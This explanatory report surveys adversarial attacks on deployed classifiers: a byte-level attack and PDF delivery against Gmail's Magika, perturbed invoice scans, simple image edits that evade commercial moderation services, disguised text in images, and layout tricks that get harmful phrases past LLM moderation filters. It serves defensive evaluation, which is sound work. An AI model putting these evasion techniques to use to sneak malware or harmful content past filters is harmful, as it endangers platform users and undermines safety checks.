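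Strong adversarial training also seems to protect against attackers who cannot see the model, at least if they use the same kind of images and small changes. Djilani and colleagues ran 13 black-box attacks, including transfer and query attacks, against leading ImageNet defences, with changes limited to 4/255. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded 87.39% of the time against an undefended network and 2.17% of the time against a defence from 2020. Networks that withstood AutoAttack were also better at withstanding black-box attacks. The researchers conclude that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness.

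This seems to conflict with the harm that adversarial training did in the DUMB studies, but the defences differed. Djilani and colleagues chose networks that had already done well in strong white-box tests. In the DUMB studies, the researchers altered only a fifth of the training images and didn't test the retrained networks with new white-box attacks. The ImageNet tests also didn't include a change like the switch to unfamiliar faces. A good AutoAttack score is therefore better evidence of protection than knowing only that a developer used adversarial training, but that protection may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs.

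A robust network can also help people attack other robust networks. Djilani and colleagues found that robust surrogates raised attack success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points. For the BASES attack, the rate against the most robust targets rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared 36 models and also found that attacks built on adversarially trained ones transferred better. A secret model can therefore become easier to attack when someone else publishes a robust one, even though the secret model's white-box score stays the same.

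White-box scores can also understate the risk from attackers without access to the model. These attackers may make larger changes than the test allowed, send unfamiliar kinds of input, or need only one success, whereas the score averages over many moments.

White-box scores indicate large differences in black-box security more reliably than small ones. On familiar kinds of images, a network that keeps 60% accuracy under AutoAttack is probably safer from attackers who cannot see the model than one that keeps almost none. A three-point lead is weak evidence, because Djilani and colleagues found that protection against black-box attacks was levelling off among the best defences. Even a large lead may disappear if the system will receive unfamiliar inputs. In that case, the buyer should test the candidates on those inputs, using attacks built on several different surrogate models.

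## Screening files and attachments

In 2024, Google published the neural network that Gmail used to identify the types of email attachments, so anyone could practise attacks on an exact copy of one part of Gmail's malware defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* measured how easily an attacker could fool that network, then tested whether a malicious file could get through Gmail itself. Few studies do both. The researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind and had the Gmail team's permission.

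### Why Gmail added a file-type classifier

Thorough malware scanning takes too much time and computing power to run on every attachment, so Gmail works in stages. A fast check first looks for signatures, which are telltale features of known malware. If it finds none, a second stage identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as one for malicious PDFs.

The published network, Magika, is one of the tools in the second stage. It is tiny, with parameters that take up about one megabyte. As Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Magika*, it reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end, and chooses among 113 file types. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines two shares. For PDFs, precision is the share of files labelled PDF that really are PDFs, and recall is the share of real PDFs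 that get the label:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Magika's average F1 score was 99% on 1.2 million test files. On the file types that both could identify, it scored 12 percentage points higher than the best existing tool. The improvement was 49 points for VBA, the language of macros in Office documents, and 12 points for JavaScript. There was no improvement for PDFs, because existing tools already identified them almost perfectly.

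The 12 points come from a benchmark in which every file type is equally common, so they don't describe Gmail's traffic. For files in Google's services, Google's *Magika* (2024) reports a 50% improvement in accuracy over the company's earlier handwritten rules. As a result, 11% more files reached Google's specialised scanners for malicious documents. This improved security, since those files would otherwise have missed the most suitable scan.

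But the benchmark barely tests the network on deliberately disguised files. Many of the test files came from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. Fratantonio and colleagues left out every VirusTotal file that any engine had flagged as malicious, because such files are more likely to hide their type. The 99% figure therefore excludes many of the files that matter most to a malware scanner. The researchers also warned that small changes to a file might fool the network, and that making it resistant would take significant work. Gmail added the network for its accuracy on ordinary files.

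### Changing a few bytes

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* tested 1,130 files, ten of each type. Because Gmail's model had the same parameters as the public version of Magika, the researchers could run a white-box attack. They adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack on language models, to work on files. Their version uses the gradient to find the bytes that most affect Magika's output, tries other values for them, keeps the best change and repeats.

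The first attacks did not require the altered file to still open. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika mislabel 90% of the files. Five bytes is a tiny part of a large file, but about 0.3% of the bytes that Magika reads.

They then allowed only changes that left the file working, such as edits inside comments that other programs skip. They tested this on seven common formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG images, JavaScript and Linux programs. With up to 13 bytes changed, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time in every format, and with more changes it always succeeded. Office documents needed the most changes.

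These figures count Magika's labelling errors and don't show how much malware would reach an inbox. The 1,130 files came from Magika's own test set, so few of them are likely to have been malicious. The researchers confirmed that malware still worked after the changes only for the files in their Gmail demonstration. Any wrong label also counted as a successful attack, even if it didn't help the attacker. For instance, a Word document mislabelled as a spreadsheet might still go to a scanner for Office malware.

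### A private model for Gmail

Google could no longer keep the public model secret, but it could give Gmail a different one, so that attackers would have to build attacks on substitutes. The researchers tested several ways of making the private model different. The simplest was to retrain the same network from a new random starting point. An attack built on one retrained copy succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes. When the attacker trained more copies and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the success rate rose almost to the white-box level.

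The other standard methods also had weaknesses:

| Change to the private model | Effect on the attack | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Different architecture | Fewer attacks transfer from a single substitute | Substitutes with varied architectures transfer better |
| Reading different parts of the file | Much lower success with a single substitute | Success above 90% with a large set of substitutes, up to 4,096 in the tests |
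| Adversarial training | Better resistance to changes of a few bytes | Almost no protection once the attacker changes more bytes than the training covered |
| Training the public model so that its gradients differ from the private one's | Lower success with a single substitute | Success rises again as the attacker copies the method on more substitutes |

Adversarial training also lowered Magika's accuracy on ordinary files, from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of 10 bytes and to below 90% when it covered 15. At 100 billion files a week, a drop of two percentage points would mean two billion more mislabelled files each week, if Gmail's files were like those in the test. Those extra errors could send more malware to the wrong scanner than the attacks prevented by the training would have.

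### Scrambling the file with a secret key

The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles the 1,536 bytes with a secret key before the network processes them. It splits the bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and runs one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) separately on each block. AES is a common cipher that normally mixes data in ten or more rounds.

The private network can learn to recognise file types from these scrambled bytes because the key never changes, so two files that begin with the same 16 bytes still begin alike after scrambling. More rounds would hide more from the attacker, but also more of the patterns the network uses. In the tests, accuracy fell considerably as the researchers added rounds.

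An attacker without the key can't predict how changing a byte will alter the network's input. Training a substitute model with a different key doesn't help much, because the substitute learns from differently scrambled data.

The researchers tested the defence against an attacker who knew everything about the method except the key and the random choices made in training. This attacker trained 512 substitutes, each with its own key and random starting point, and searched for changes that fooled them all. With 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not have been due to the attacker's search, since changing many bytes at random can also make the defended network misclassify a file. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

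The earlier attack succeeded 35% of the time using one substitute and changing 10 bytes. The new attacker had far more substitutes and could change five times as many bytes, yet succeeded less often. The defence therefore helps against transfer attacks, although the two figures don't show exactly how much.

The 20% comes from tests on the researchers' own models, not from attacks on Gmail after the change. It also covers only attackers who rely on substitute models. According to the study, an attacker who could query the defended model directly would succeed more often, and one who obtained the key could run a white-box attack.

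The secret key protects only Gmail's version. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports that the public version had over a million downloads a month by November 2025. It gives figures for speed and the number of file types but none for robustness. The project's main page, Google's *Magika*, reports about 99% precision and recall but also gives no robustness score. A company that installs the public version to route suspicious files gives attackers the same white-box access they once had to Gmail's version.

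### One malicious PDF

To test whether fooling Magika could defeat the whole pipeline, the researchers sent a malicious PDF through Gmail. They chose one from VirusTotal that popular antivirus scanners had missed, so that the signature check wouldn't stop it.

Gmail checked a file's extension as well as Magika's result. It refused ".exe" files immediately and appeared to send every ".pdf" file to the PDF scanner, regardless of that result. Fooling Magika would therefore have made no difference for a malicious PDF that kept its extension. The researchers removed the extension, altered the file to mislead traditional file-type checks, and changed some bytes so that Magika no longer recognised it as a PDF. Gmail then delivered the file to a second account that they controlled.

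The demonstration lacks a control, because the study doesn't report whether the researchers sent the original PDF or what happened to it. A caption states that Gmail would have detected the file without the changes, but no test result supports this. The gap is more serious because popular scanners had already missed this PDF, so Gmail's PDF scanner might have missed it even without the changes.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose the attack sends a share *m* of malicious files to the wrong scanner. The right scanner catches a share *c* of them and the wrong one catches a share *w*. If routing would otherwise be perfect, the share of malware that gets through rises by

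$$m\,(c-w)$$

If the right scanner catches 95% of malware and the wrong one catches 20%, an attack that misroutes 90% of files lets through an extra 67.5% of the malware. Reducing the misrouting rate to 20% would cut this to 15%. But if the right scanner is no better than the wrong one at catching a particular kind of malware, misrouting gains the attacker nothing. The robustness tests measured only the misrouting rate, and the study doesn't give catch rates for either scanner.

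Sending Gmail four versions of the same PDF would have helped isolate Magika's effect: the original, one without its extension, one that also misled the traditional checks, and one that misled Magika as well. If Gmail had blocked the first three and delivered only the fourth, Magika's mistake would have been the likely reason for the delivery. Repeating this with a hundred malicious PDFs would have given a rough success rate for the whole pipeline.

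The demonstration shows that Gmail delivered at least one malicious file after the researchers defeated its file-type checks. Google's engineers then replaced the production model, so people who knew the system thought the weakness was worth fixing. However, one delivery isn't enough to tell how often the attack would work or how much of its success was due to Magika.

Delivering a malicious file also doesn't guarantee infection. The altered PDF opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but other operating systems may be unable to handle a file with no extension. The researchers accept that some people may be less likely to open one. An attacker could ask the recipient to restore the extension, though this might arouse suspicion.

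The extension check suggests a way to protect the pipeline without changing the model. The pipeline can send a file to every scanner that any of its checks selects, so an attacker must fool all the checks at once. This takes more scanning time, which a company would have to weigh against retraining or replacing the model.

### What the number of changed bytes tells a defender

The main results all depend on how many bytes the attacker may change, but real attackers face no such limit, because malware only has to keep working. Changing 1,000 bytes in a comment that nobody sees is no more noticeable than changing 10.

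The researchers found that in most common binary formats, an attacker could make more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes freely changeable without affecting what the file does. A limit of 50 bytes therefore excludes most of the changes an attacker could make. Criminals also alter their files routinely. According to *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*, a set of slides on Gmail's document scanner, 63% of the malicious documents that Gmail blocked differed from one day to the next.

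The researchers say that byte counts don't fully capture an attacker's effort, but they give three reasons for using them. Byte counts allow comparisons between defences, earlier malware research found that evasion gets easier as the attacker changes more of a file, and success with very few changes reveals a basic weakness in the model.

If two defences face the same attack with the same limit on how many bytes it can change, the difference in the attack's success rates can help engineers choose between them. That difference may not hold at other limits, since a defence that does better at 10 bytes could do worse at 500.

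The number of substitutes may be a better guide to the attacker's costs. Fratantonio and colleagues trained the original Magika for nearly seven days on a computer with one graphics card. If each of the 512 substitutes took as long, training them all on that computer would take more than nine years. An attacker could pay to rent hundreds of machines and finish in days. The original white-box attack could be built without training any model. The defence therefore seems to have made a transfer attack considerably more expensive, which the fall from 90% to 20% doesn't directly show.

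### Altered scans and text recognition

Companies also use AI to read files, for example to extract the amount due from a scanned invoice. Someone who sends a false invoice could try to make the software read a different amount from the one a person sees. Hiding instructions for a language model in the document is a separate attack. In the main 2025 and 2026 studies of altered scans, researchers attacked public models that they ran themselves. None of these studies tested a document-reading system in use at a company, so there is no counterpart to the Gmail demonstration.

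In the most thorough of them, *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attacked two models that answer questions directly from an image of a page. They used 1,000 real invoices and related documents, each with five questions. With white-box access, they used PGD to push a model towards a false answer of their choice, such as "No Answer". They saved each altered page as an ordinary image file and tested it on an unmodified copy of the model.

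| Model | Changes across the whole page | Changes in one small square |
|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct | Nearly 100% success | Nearly 100% success |
| Donut | Just under 80% success | Below 20% success |

Donut was harder to attack than the table suggests. Attacks on the whole page could change each pixel value by up to 32 brightness steps for Donut but only 8 for Pix2Struct, and the attack ran for 100 rounds on Donut but 20 on Pix2Struct. The square covered less than 2% of a typical page, and pixel values inside it could change by up to 96 steps. It could be visible, but a sender might pass it off as a stamp or logo.

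When Pintore and colleagues tried to control two answers on the same page, their attack's success rate against Donut fell almost to zero. The attacker also had to know the exact question in advance, because the attack didn't work on questions it hadn't been built for. An attacker could plausibly know the question if a company asks the same one about every invoice.

The results are hard to apply to a working payment system. Pintore and colleagues write that the method could produce false payment amounts, but their tests used a fixed set of phrases such as "Retry". A payment system would probably reject "Retry" as an amount, whereas a plausible false number might be accepted. The models also performed poorly on unaltered pages, where their answers scored only 51% and 41% on a measure of similarity to the correct ones. A company that pays invoices automatically would presumably want a better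 model, which might be easier or harder to attack.

Some tests give the attacker access that a person sending a scan wouldn't have. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines models that receive words and their positions from a separate text-recognition program. In one of its six scenarios, the attacker moves the recorded positions without changing the image or the text, which someone who only submits a scan can't do directly.

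Large, visible changes can do more damage than the small ones in standard tests. Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, wanted to stop students from copying assignments into chatbots, so here the teacher alters the page and the student's software tries to read it. They changed the spacing, varied the darkness of the letters and laid stripes over the text. Three text-recognition programs then read nine assignments, and ChatGPT tried to complete each one from the recognised text:

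| Program | Character error rate, original | Character error rate, altered | ChatGPT failure rate, original | ChatGPT failure rate, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 2.3% | 100% | 5.6% | 100% |
| EasyOCR | 6.9% | 55.9% | 5.6% | 22.2% |
| GOT-OCR2 | 30.7% | 48.1% | 11.1% | 44.4% |

On the altered pages, EasyOCR made more character errors than GOT-OCR2, yet ChatGPT failed half as often with EasyOCR's text. Ranking the two programs by character errors would have given the wrong order for the final task. With only nine assignments, the difference could be due to chance. Another plausible explanation is that a language model can often guess a misspelled word but can't restore a missing instruction.

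Salaun and colleagues also ran optimised attacks that changed selected lines by a limited amount. At limits of 8 and 16 brightness steps, these attacks barely affected EasyOCR or Tesseract. At 64 steps, the strongest attack raised the character error rate on those lines to about 50%, but it often needed thousands of queries. Stripes alone, which needed no queries, raised the error rate by an average of 36 percentage points.

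People may also struggle to read some of these pages. Four readability experts found vertical stripes readable but diagonal ones unreadable, and the main test used stripes at a 25-degree angle. A fraudster who wants a person to approve an invoice would have to avoid such obvious damage.

Attackers who can see only the recognised text have had little success so far. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study that attacked the public model DeepSeek-OCR with changes of up to 8 brightness steps and at most 181 queries per page. No attack met the study's standard for success on any of the nine pages in the main test. On a separate demonstration page, the model got stuck repeating itself, and its output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. Attempts to make it produce a particular false text failed.

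The zero successes in nine pages are weak evidence of security, partly because 181 queries is a small budget. The test also required a much larger change than a fraudster needs. Sun and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the new text's similarity to the original fell to 5% or less. If an attack changed one digit of the amount due on a page of 2,000 characters, the similarity would still be 99.95%. The attack would count as a failure, even though the company might pay the wrong amount.

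## Screening images and text for harmful content

Social networks and forums use AI models to screen uploads for sexual content, violence, self-harm and hate. Someone trying to get such material through has to fool the model while keeping the content recognisable to people. People can still recognise what an image shows after changes far larger than the 8 brightness steps that many robustness tests allow.

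### From a category score to a decision

A typical moderation model computes a number *z* for each category of harm and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If *z* is 2.4 for sexual content, the score is 0.92. A platform might block anything that scores 0.8 or more, send scores from 0.5 to 0.8 to a human reviewer and publish the rest. If someone alters the image so that *z* falls to 0.4, the score drops to 0.60 and a reviewer sees it. If *z* falls to −0.2, the score drops to 0.45 and the platform publishes the image. A test with a single threshold of 0.8 would count both alterations as successful attacks, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would count only the second. The attack success rate of a moderation model therefore depends on a setting that each platform can choose.

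Commercial services return their results in different forms. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested three. OpenAI's omni-moderation gives a score for each category and its own yes-or-no decision. Amazon Rekognition returns labels such as "Graphic Violence", each with a confidence score. Google Cloud SafeSearch rates five categories on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

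To compare the services, the researchers had to choose thresholds for two of them. They counted an image as flagged if Amazon returned any label, or if Google rated at least one relevant category "likely" or "very likely". A platform that acted only on Amazon's high-confidence labels would miss at least as many images as Amazon's service missed in this test.

### Seven simple changes and three commercial services

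The researchers sent about 600,000 queries to the three services, using seven changes that ordinary image software can make. Removing the colour, inverting the colours, and swapping the red, green and blue channels are fixed changes. The other four, two kinds of blur and two kinds of random noise, can be adjusted in strength. An uploader can make all of these changes without gradients, a surrogate model or feedback from the service.

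All three services screened the same 1,000 pornographic images. In this table, the rates for altered images are shares of the images that each service had flagged before the change:

| | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged when unaltered | 96.2% | 98.5% | 91.2% |
| Got through with inverted colours | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Got through in greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Got through with swapped colour channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
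| Got through with salt-and-pepper noise, similarity at least 0.6 | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

Amazon's and Google's detection rates on unaltered images were 2.3 percentage points apart, but colour inversion got images past Amazon seven times as often as past Google. Of the 1,000 images, Google flagged about 923 both before and after inversion, OpenAI 838 and Amazon 539. Amazon ranked second on unaltered images, ahead of OpenAI, but last by a wide margin after inversion.

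The reason for Amazon's weakness is unclear. Its model doesn't simply rely on colour, since removing all colour let only 1.77% of the flagged images through. Amazon doesn't publish enough about the model for outsiders to investigate further.

The gap was much smaller for salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Amazon again let the most images through, but only about one and a half times as many as OpenAI. The sevenfold difference therefore applies to one particular change and doesn't measure how much weaker Amazon's service is in general. For each image, the researchers applied the strongest noise that kept its similarity to the original at 0.6 or above, using a measure that compares the structure of two images at several scales and equals 1 when they are identical. A program calculated the similarity, so the threshold only roughly reflects human judgement.

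With no similarity threshold, adding enough noise got almost every flagged image past OpenAI's service. Very strong noise can destroy the picture, which makes this result less alarming, but half of the images got through at or below about 40% of the maximum strength tested.

For other kinds of harm, the researchers tested only OpenAI's service, using part of UnsafeBench, a collection of photographs and AI-generated images. Inversion got 34.66% of the flagged images through, compared with 8.11% for pornography. Averaged over all the changes, self-harm images got through most often, followed by sexual images and then violent ones. A robustness score measured on pornography could therefore lead a platform to overestimate how well it blocks self-harm images.

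The service may have flagged some of these images by a narrow margin, in which case a small drop in the score would change the decision.

The researchers also tested a collection of 11,605 memes, some of them hateful. OpenAI's service flagged 1,337, and inversion got 21.47% of those past it. The service checks for hate only in text, not in images, so it must have flagged these memes for something else, such as violence. The 21.47% is therefore weak evidence of how well the service resists disguised hate.

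In all these tests, the researchers used each service's own decision on the unaltered image as the baseline, instead of the labels supplied with the collection. This avoids counting labelling errors as failures of the service. *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found inconsistent or disputed labels in five popular benchmarks of unsafe images, and the maintainers of two have confirmed corrections. However, the attack success rate then excludes harmful images that the service misses even when they are unaltered, so a service that flags only the most obvious cases could look very robust.

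The study has three main limits as a forecast of how many harmful images would reach users. It has no evidence on how often uploaders make these changes. It tested the services without the human reviewers, user reports and account bans that a platform may add, so real attacks could succeed less often than the test suggests. It also applied fixed kinds of change without searching for the one most likely to fool the model, so a determined attacker could succeed more often.

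### An optimised attack on explicit-image detection

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, searched for the change to each image that would most mislead a detector. Their main targets were detectors built on CLIP, a public model that turns an image into a list of numbers. Images with similar content get similar lists. Each detector compares a new image with 1,500 labelled reference images (500 harmless, 500 explicit and 500 in between) and gives it the label of the one whose list is most similar.

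The attack ran 200 rounds of APGD, the self-adjusting method used in AutoAttack, and changed each pixel value by at most 8 brightness steps. It pushed the list for an explicit image towards the lists for 16 harmless images. The attacker had full access to the model but didn't know the reference images. The researchers consider this setup realistic because companies often use public models but would keep their reference images private.

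| Model used by the detector | Explicit images recognised, unaltered | Explicit images recognised under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| DreamSim, which combines three models | 95.6% | 5.4% |
| CLIP with adversarial training | 92.2% | 75.0% |

DreamSim was the best of the three on unaltered explicit images but recognised almost none under attack. Adversarial training raised CLIP's result under attack from 4.2% to 75.0%. On ordinary input, the detector then recognised slightly more explicit images than before and slightly fewer harmless ones (88.6% instead of 89.4%). Adversarial training reduced performance on ordinary input much more for Gmail's file-type classifier, so a developer has to measure this loss for each task.

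The researchers also attacked a detector that the organisation LAION had used to remove 176 million images, about 3% of the total, from a public dataset for training AI models. The detector recognised 99.6% of unaltered explicit images, but only 28.2% under the same kind of attack and none when the attacker had full access to it. Combining it with the adversarially trained CLIP raised the 28.2% to 91.0%, but also raised the share of harmless images wrongly flagged from 1.8% to 10.4%. A research group cleaning a dataset might accept that increase, but a social network would be removing or reviewing about one in ten harmless pictures.

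### Does resistance to small changes carry over to visible ones?

The 75.0% would be more useful to a platform if models that withstand tiny changes also withstood noise, patterns and overlays. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of resistance in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*. The researchers, from Google and Google DeepMind, created 22 strong, visible changes, such as laying a coloured pattern or small icons over a picture. They modelled these on tricks they had seen people use against Google's image classifiers.

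The researchers applied 22 types of change to photographs of everyday things in 16 broad classes, such as dogs and birds. They tuned each change so that a person could still recognise at least 48 of 50 sample images. Three of the changes never appeared in training. In the main test, a network got credit for an image only if it classified the image correctly under all three.

Adversarial training against changes of up to 4 brightness steps (4/255) made networks worse at recognising images under the three visible changes. Training on the other 19 visible changes gave no protection against small changes. If the same is true of moderation models, a platform that chose a model for its robust accuracy at 4/255 could have less protection against the tricks its users try.

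The result may not apply to every model or every visible change. The test images weren't harmful, and the adversarially trained CLIP is a different kind of model. Earlier research found that adversarial training can help with common kinds of image damage, and Stimberg and colleagues think their result differs because their changes alter the picture so drastically. A buyer should therefore test both kinds of resistance.

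Networks trained on all 19 changes recognised images altered in those ways very well, but improved much less on the three new ones. Some larger networks trained on none of the changes did better on the new ones than a smaller network trained on all 19. A platform that retrains its model on last month's altered images and tests it on similar ones could therefore greatly overestimate its protection against new kinds of alteration.

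Training also cannot help if the model receives something different from what the viewer sees. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which this mismatch got all 100 sexual images past six commercial moderation services that had flagged every one in plain form.

### Altered images in illegal advertising

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) provide the best field evidence on what uploaders do. They collected about 4.04 million images in 2018 from the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo. Both platforms ban explicit content, but advertisers posted it to attract customers to pornographic apps, gambling sites and other illegal services.

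The researchers built a tool that looked for pictures containing contact details, such as a web address or QR code. It then searched for people in each picture and checked those regions separately for explicit content, so noise elsewhere in the picture had less effect. The tool found 4,353 altered advertising images, about one in 930 of those collected.

They ran four widely used detectors on these images:

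| Detector | Share of the altered images detected |
|---|---|
| Yahoo Open NSFW | 39.7% |
| Baidu's image-screening service | 35.5% |
| Google Cloud Vision | about 30% |
| Clarifai | 28.5% |

All four detectors missed the same 35.6% of the images. These figures aren't detection rates for all altered pornography, because the researchers counted an image only if at least one of the four detectors had missed it. Leaving out the altered images that all four caught makes the detectors look worse. The count also leaves out images that the researchers' own tool missed, which may be the best disguised. In a check on 500 labelled images, the tool found 85% of the altered advertisements, and 91% of its reports were correct.

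About half of the images had added noise. More than a third had something covering part of the picture, a quarter were rotated and a fifth were blurred. Only 3.7% had altered colours. If advertisers still alter images in similar ways, the noise results for the three commercial services are more relevant than the colour inversion results, and the sevenfold gap between Amazon and the other two matters less than its size suggests.

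The researchers also looked for images with almost invisible changes that fooled all four detectors, and found none. To check whether their tool would have noticed such images, they made 200 with a gradient attack on Yahoo's detector, which classified all of them as harmless. The tool found 196. This check makes their result stronger evidence than the lack of known gradient attacks in phishing.

A platform's other defences also affected how long advertisers could keep posting. By 30 August 2018, Baidu Tieba had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 accounts that had posted these images, while 399 of 472 such accounts on Sina Weibo were still active. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers collected Tieba's images earlier, which gave it more time to act. Still, robustness tests of image models don't measure how quickly a platform removes the accounts behind the images.

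More recent evidence shows that people still disguise harmful images, but it doesn't show how often they succeed. Stimberg and colleagues wrote in 2023 that malicious users were altering images daily and at scale. Bao and colleagues cite a British survey in which 55% of 14- to 17-year-olds had encountered inappropriate sexual or violent content online, mostly without looking for it. The survey doesn't separate disguised images from undisguised ones that moderation missed.

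The results from 2018 may not apply outside China either. Yuan and colleagues found only six altered advertisements in a smaller check of 80,000 images from Twitter. They suggest that strict censorship in China gives advertisers a stronger reason to disguise explicit images.

### Comparing uploads with known images

Many of the Chinese advertisements were copies. Accounts posted one image 4,171 times, and in the largest campaign 1,238 of 1,325 images were altered versions of a single picture. Once a reviewer has identified such a picture, a platform can search for copies without classifying each one. Similar searches help find known images of child sexual abuse. According to Croce and colleagues, LAION's dataset was filtered this way after links to such images turned up in it.

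An exact digital fingerprint of an image file no longer matches once someone changes a single pixel. Matching systems can instead use a perceptual hash, a short string of bits that changes little when the image changes little. The system counts the bits that differ between an upload's hash and each stored hash, and reports a match if the count is low enough.

Yuan and colleagues used 128-bit hashes to compare frames of animated images. A system using hashes of that length might count two images as a match if they differ in at most 16 bits, or in at most 40. The higher limit catches copies that have been altered more heavily but also produces more false matches. If the bits of unrelated images agreed only by chance, two such images would differ in 16 bits or fewer about once in 3 × 10¹⁸ comparisons, and in 40 or fewer about once in 75,000. With a list of a million known images, the higher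 limit would then produce an average of about 13 false matches for every harmless upload. Real images share patterns, so false matches are probably more common than this.

A robustness score for a perceptual hash should be reported with the matching limit, because the same altered copy can match at a limit of 40 bits but fail to match at 16. Tests that allow only small changes to an image may also be more relevant here than in advertising, since someone sharing a known picture may want to preserve its quality. Researchers have published attacks on NeuralHash, Apple's neural-network perceptual hash. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) addresses how to strengthen such hashes without retraining them.

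### Harmful messages inside images

A moderation model also has to read text that appears in pictures. In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that handle both images and text could do this when the message was disguised. Of their 1,700 images, 1,100 came from online communities where people try to evade moderation, and the researchers generated the other 600. In some images the words were hard to make out, for example because they were tiny, partly covered or blended into a landscape. In others the words were legible, but an innocent setting hid their meaning. The researchers kept an image only if at least two of three people could read its message.

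Each model had to write down the text it saw and then judge whether the image was safe. GPT-5 judged 98.6% of the images safe, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 84.5% safe. For four versions of the public model Qwen3-VL, the figure was between 87.7% and 91.9%, and the largest version did little better than the smallest. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and may read such images better.

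Better text recognition would solve only part of the problem. When the words were hard to see, Gemini copied out the harmful text in 22.6% of cases. When an innocent setting hid the meaning, it copied out the text in 64.2% of cases but still did not flag 83.7% of the images. Some of those decisions may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. The main results don't include the same messages without any disguise, so they don't show how many the models would have flagged in plain form.

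The researchers tried two defences and measured how each affected 1,700 harmless images or a sample of them:

| Defence | Disguised images passed as safe | Harmless images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed step-by-step instructions for the largest Qwen3-VL | 90.4% before, 83.2% after | 1.5% before, 4.2% after |
| Extra training for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL | 95.0% before, 13.5% after | 1.6% before, 8.2% after |

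Extra training greatly improves detection, but the added false alarms could make it expensive to use. Suppose a platform receives 10 million images a day and 10,000 of them carry disguised messages, about the share of altered advertisements in the Chinese collection. With extra training, the model would catch about 8,650 of these, up from 500. It would also wrongly flag about 819,000 harmless images, up from 160,000. That is about 80 more false alarms for each additional disguised message caught.

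The 13.5% may also be too optimistic for new disguises, because the test images used the same nine techniques as the training images. After training, the model flagged far more images but copied out the harmful text only somewhat more often (34.9% of the time instead of 24.8%). Li and colleagues infer that it had mainly learned what disguised images look like. An uploader who uses a disguise that looks different might get past it as easily as before the training.

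### Text that people can read and filters miss

People notice emphasis and the arrangement of words on the page, whereas most text filters process a sequence of words and word pieces. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) exploited this difference by placing short harmful phrases inside harmless reviews and using layout and formatting to make the phrases stand out to readers.

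They first tested which arrangements people could read. Two rounds of user studies narrowed 108 arrangements to ten, each of which at least 80% of participants could read correctly. They then tried these on 13 moderation systems. The table gives the shares of harmful phrases that five of the systems detected before and after the change, when the attacker had one attempt and used an arrangement that 92% of participants had recognised:

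| System | Hate | Sexual content | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 95.6% before, 2.9% after | 97.2% before, 2.8% after | 90.9% before, 0% after |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 86.8% before, 11.8% after | 86.1% before, 16.7% after | 88.6% before, 13.6% after |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% before, 11.8% after | 97.2% before, 8.3% after | 100% before, 6.8% after |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91.2% before, 0% after | 88.9% before, 0% after | 97.7% before, 0% after |
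| Perspective API | 77.9% before, 1.5% after | 94.4% before, 5.9% after | 79.5% before, 2.3% after |

Small differences between systems may be due to chance, because some categories contained few phrases. For example, OpenAI's 2.8% for sexual content appears to be one phrase out of 36. The overall fall is much too large to be due to chance. With three attempts, the attack reduced detection to below 1%, using only arrangements that at least 86% of participants had recognised.

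As with phishing pages, a message succeeds only if it gets past the filter and people understand it. About 4.4% of the hateful phrases got past OpenAI's filter unaltered, compared with 97.1% after they were altered. If 92% of readers recognised the altered phrases, about 89% of attempts would succeed. The real figure may be lower, since people scrolling through a feed probably read less carefully than study participants.

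Layout and formatting account for only part of the effect. Mixing the harmful words into harmless text got about 70% of messages past the Perspective API, and adding the visual cues raised this to 99%. Even a filter that could process the formatting could therefore fail, partly because the harmless words outnumber the harmful ones.

The choice of attack also changed how the systems ranked. Yang and colleagues tried three older attacks that misspell words, replace characters or swap in synonyms. These got about 33% of messages past Azure, a higher share than for most other systems, but at most 10% past GPT-4o. Against the new attack, Azure detected more than GPT-4o did in every category of harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was among the more resistant systems in both tests.

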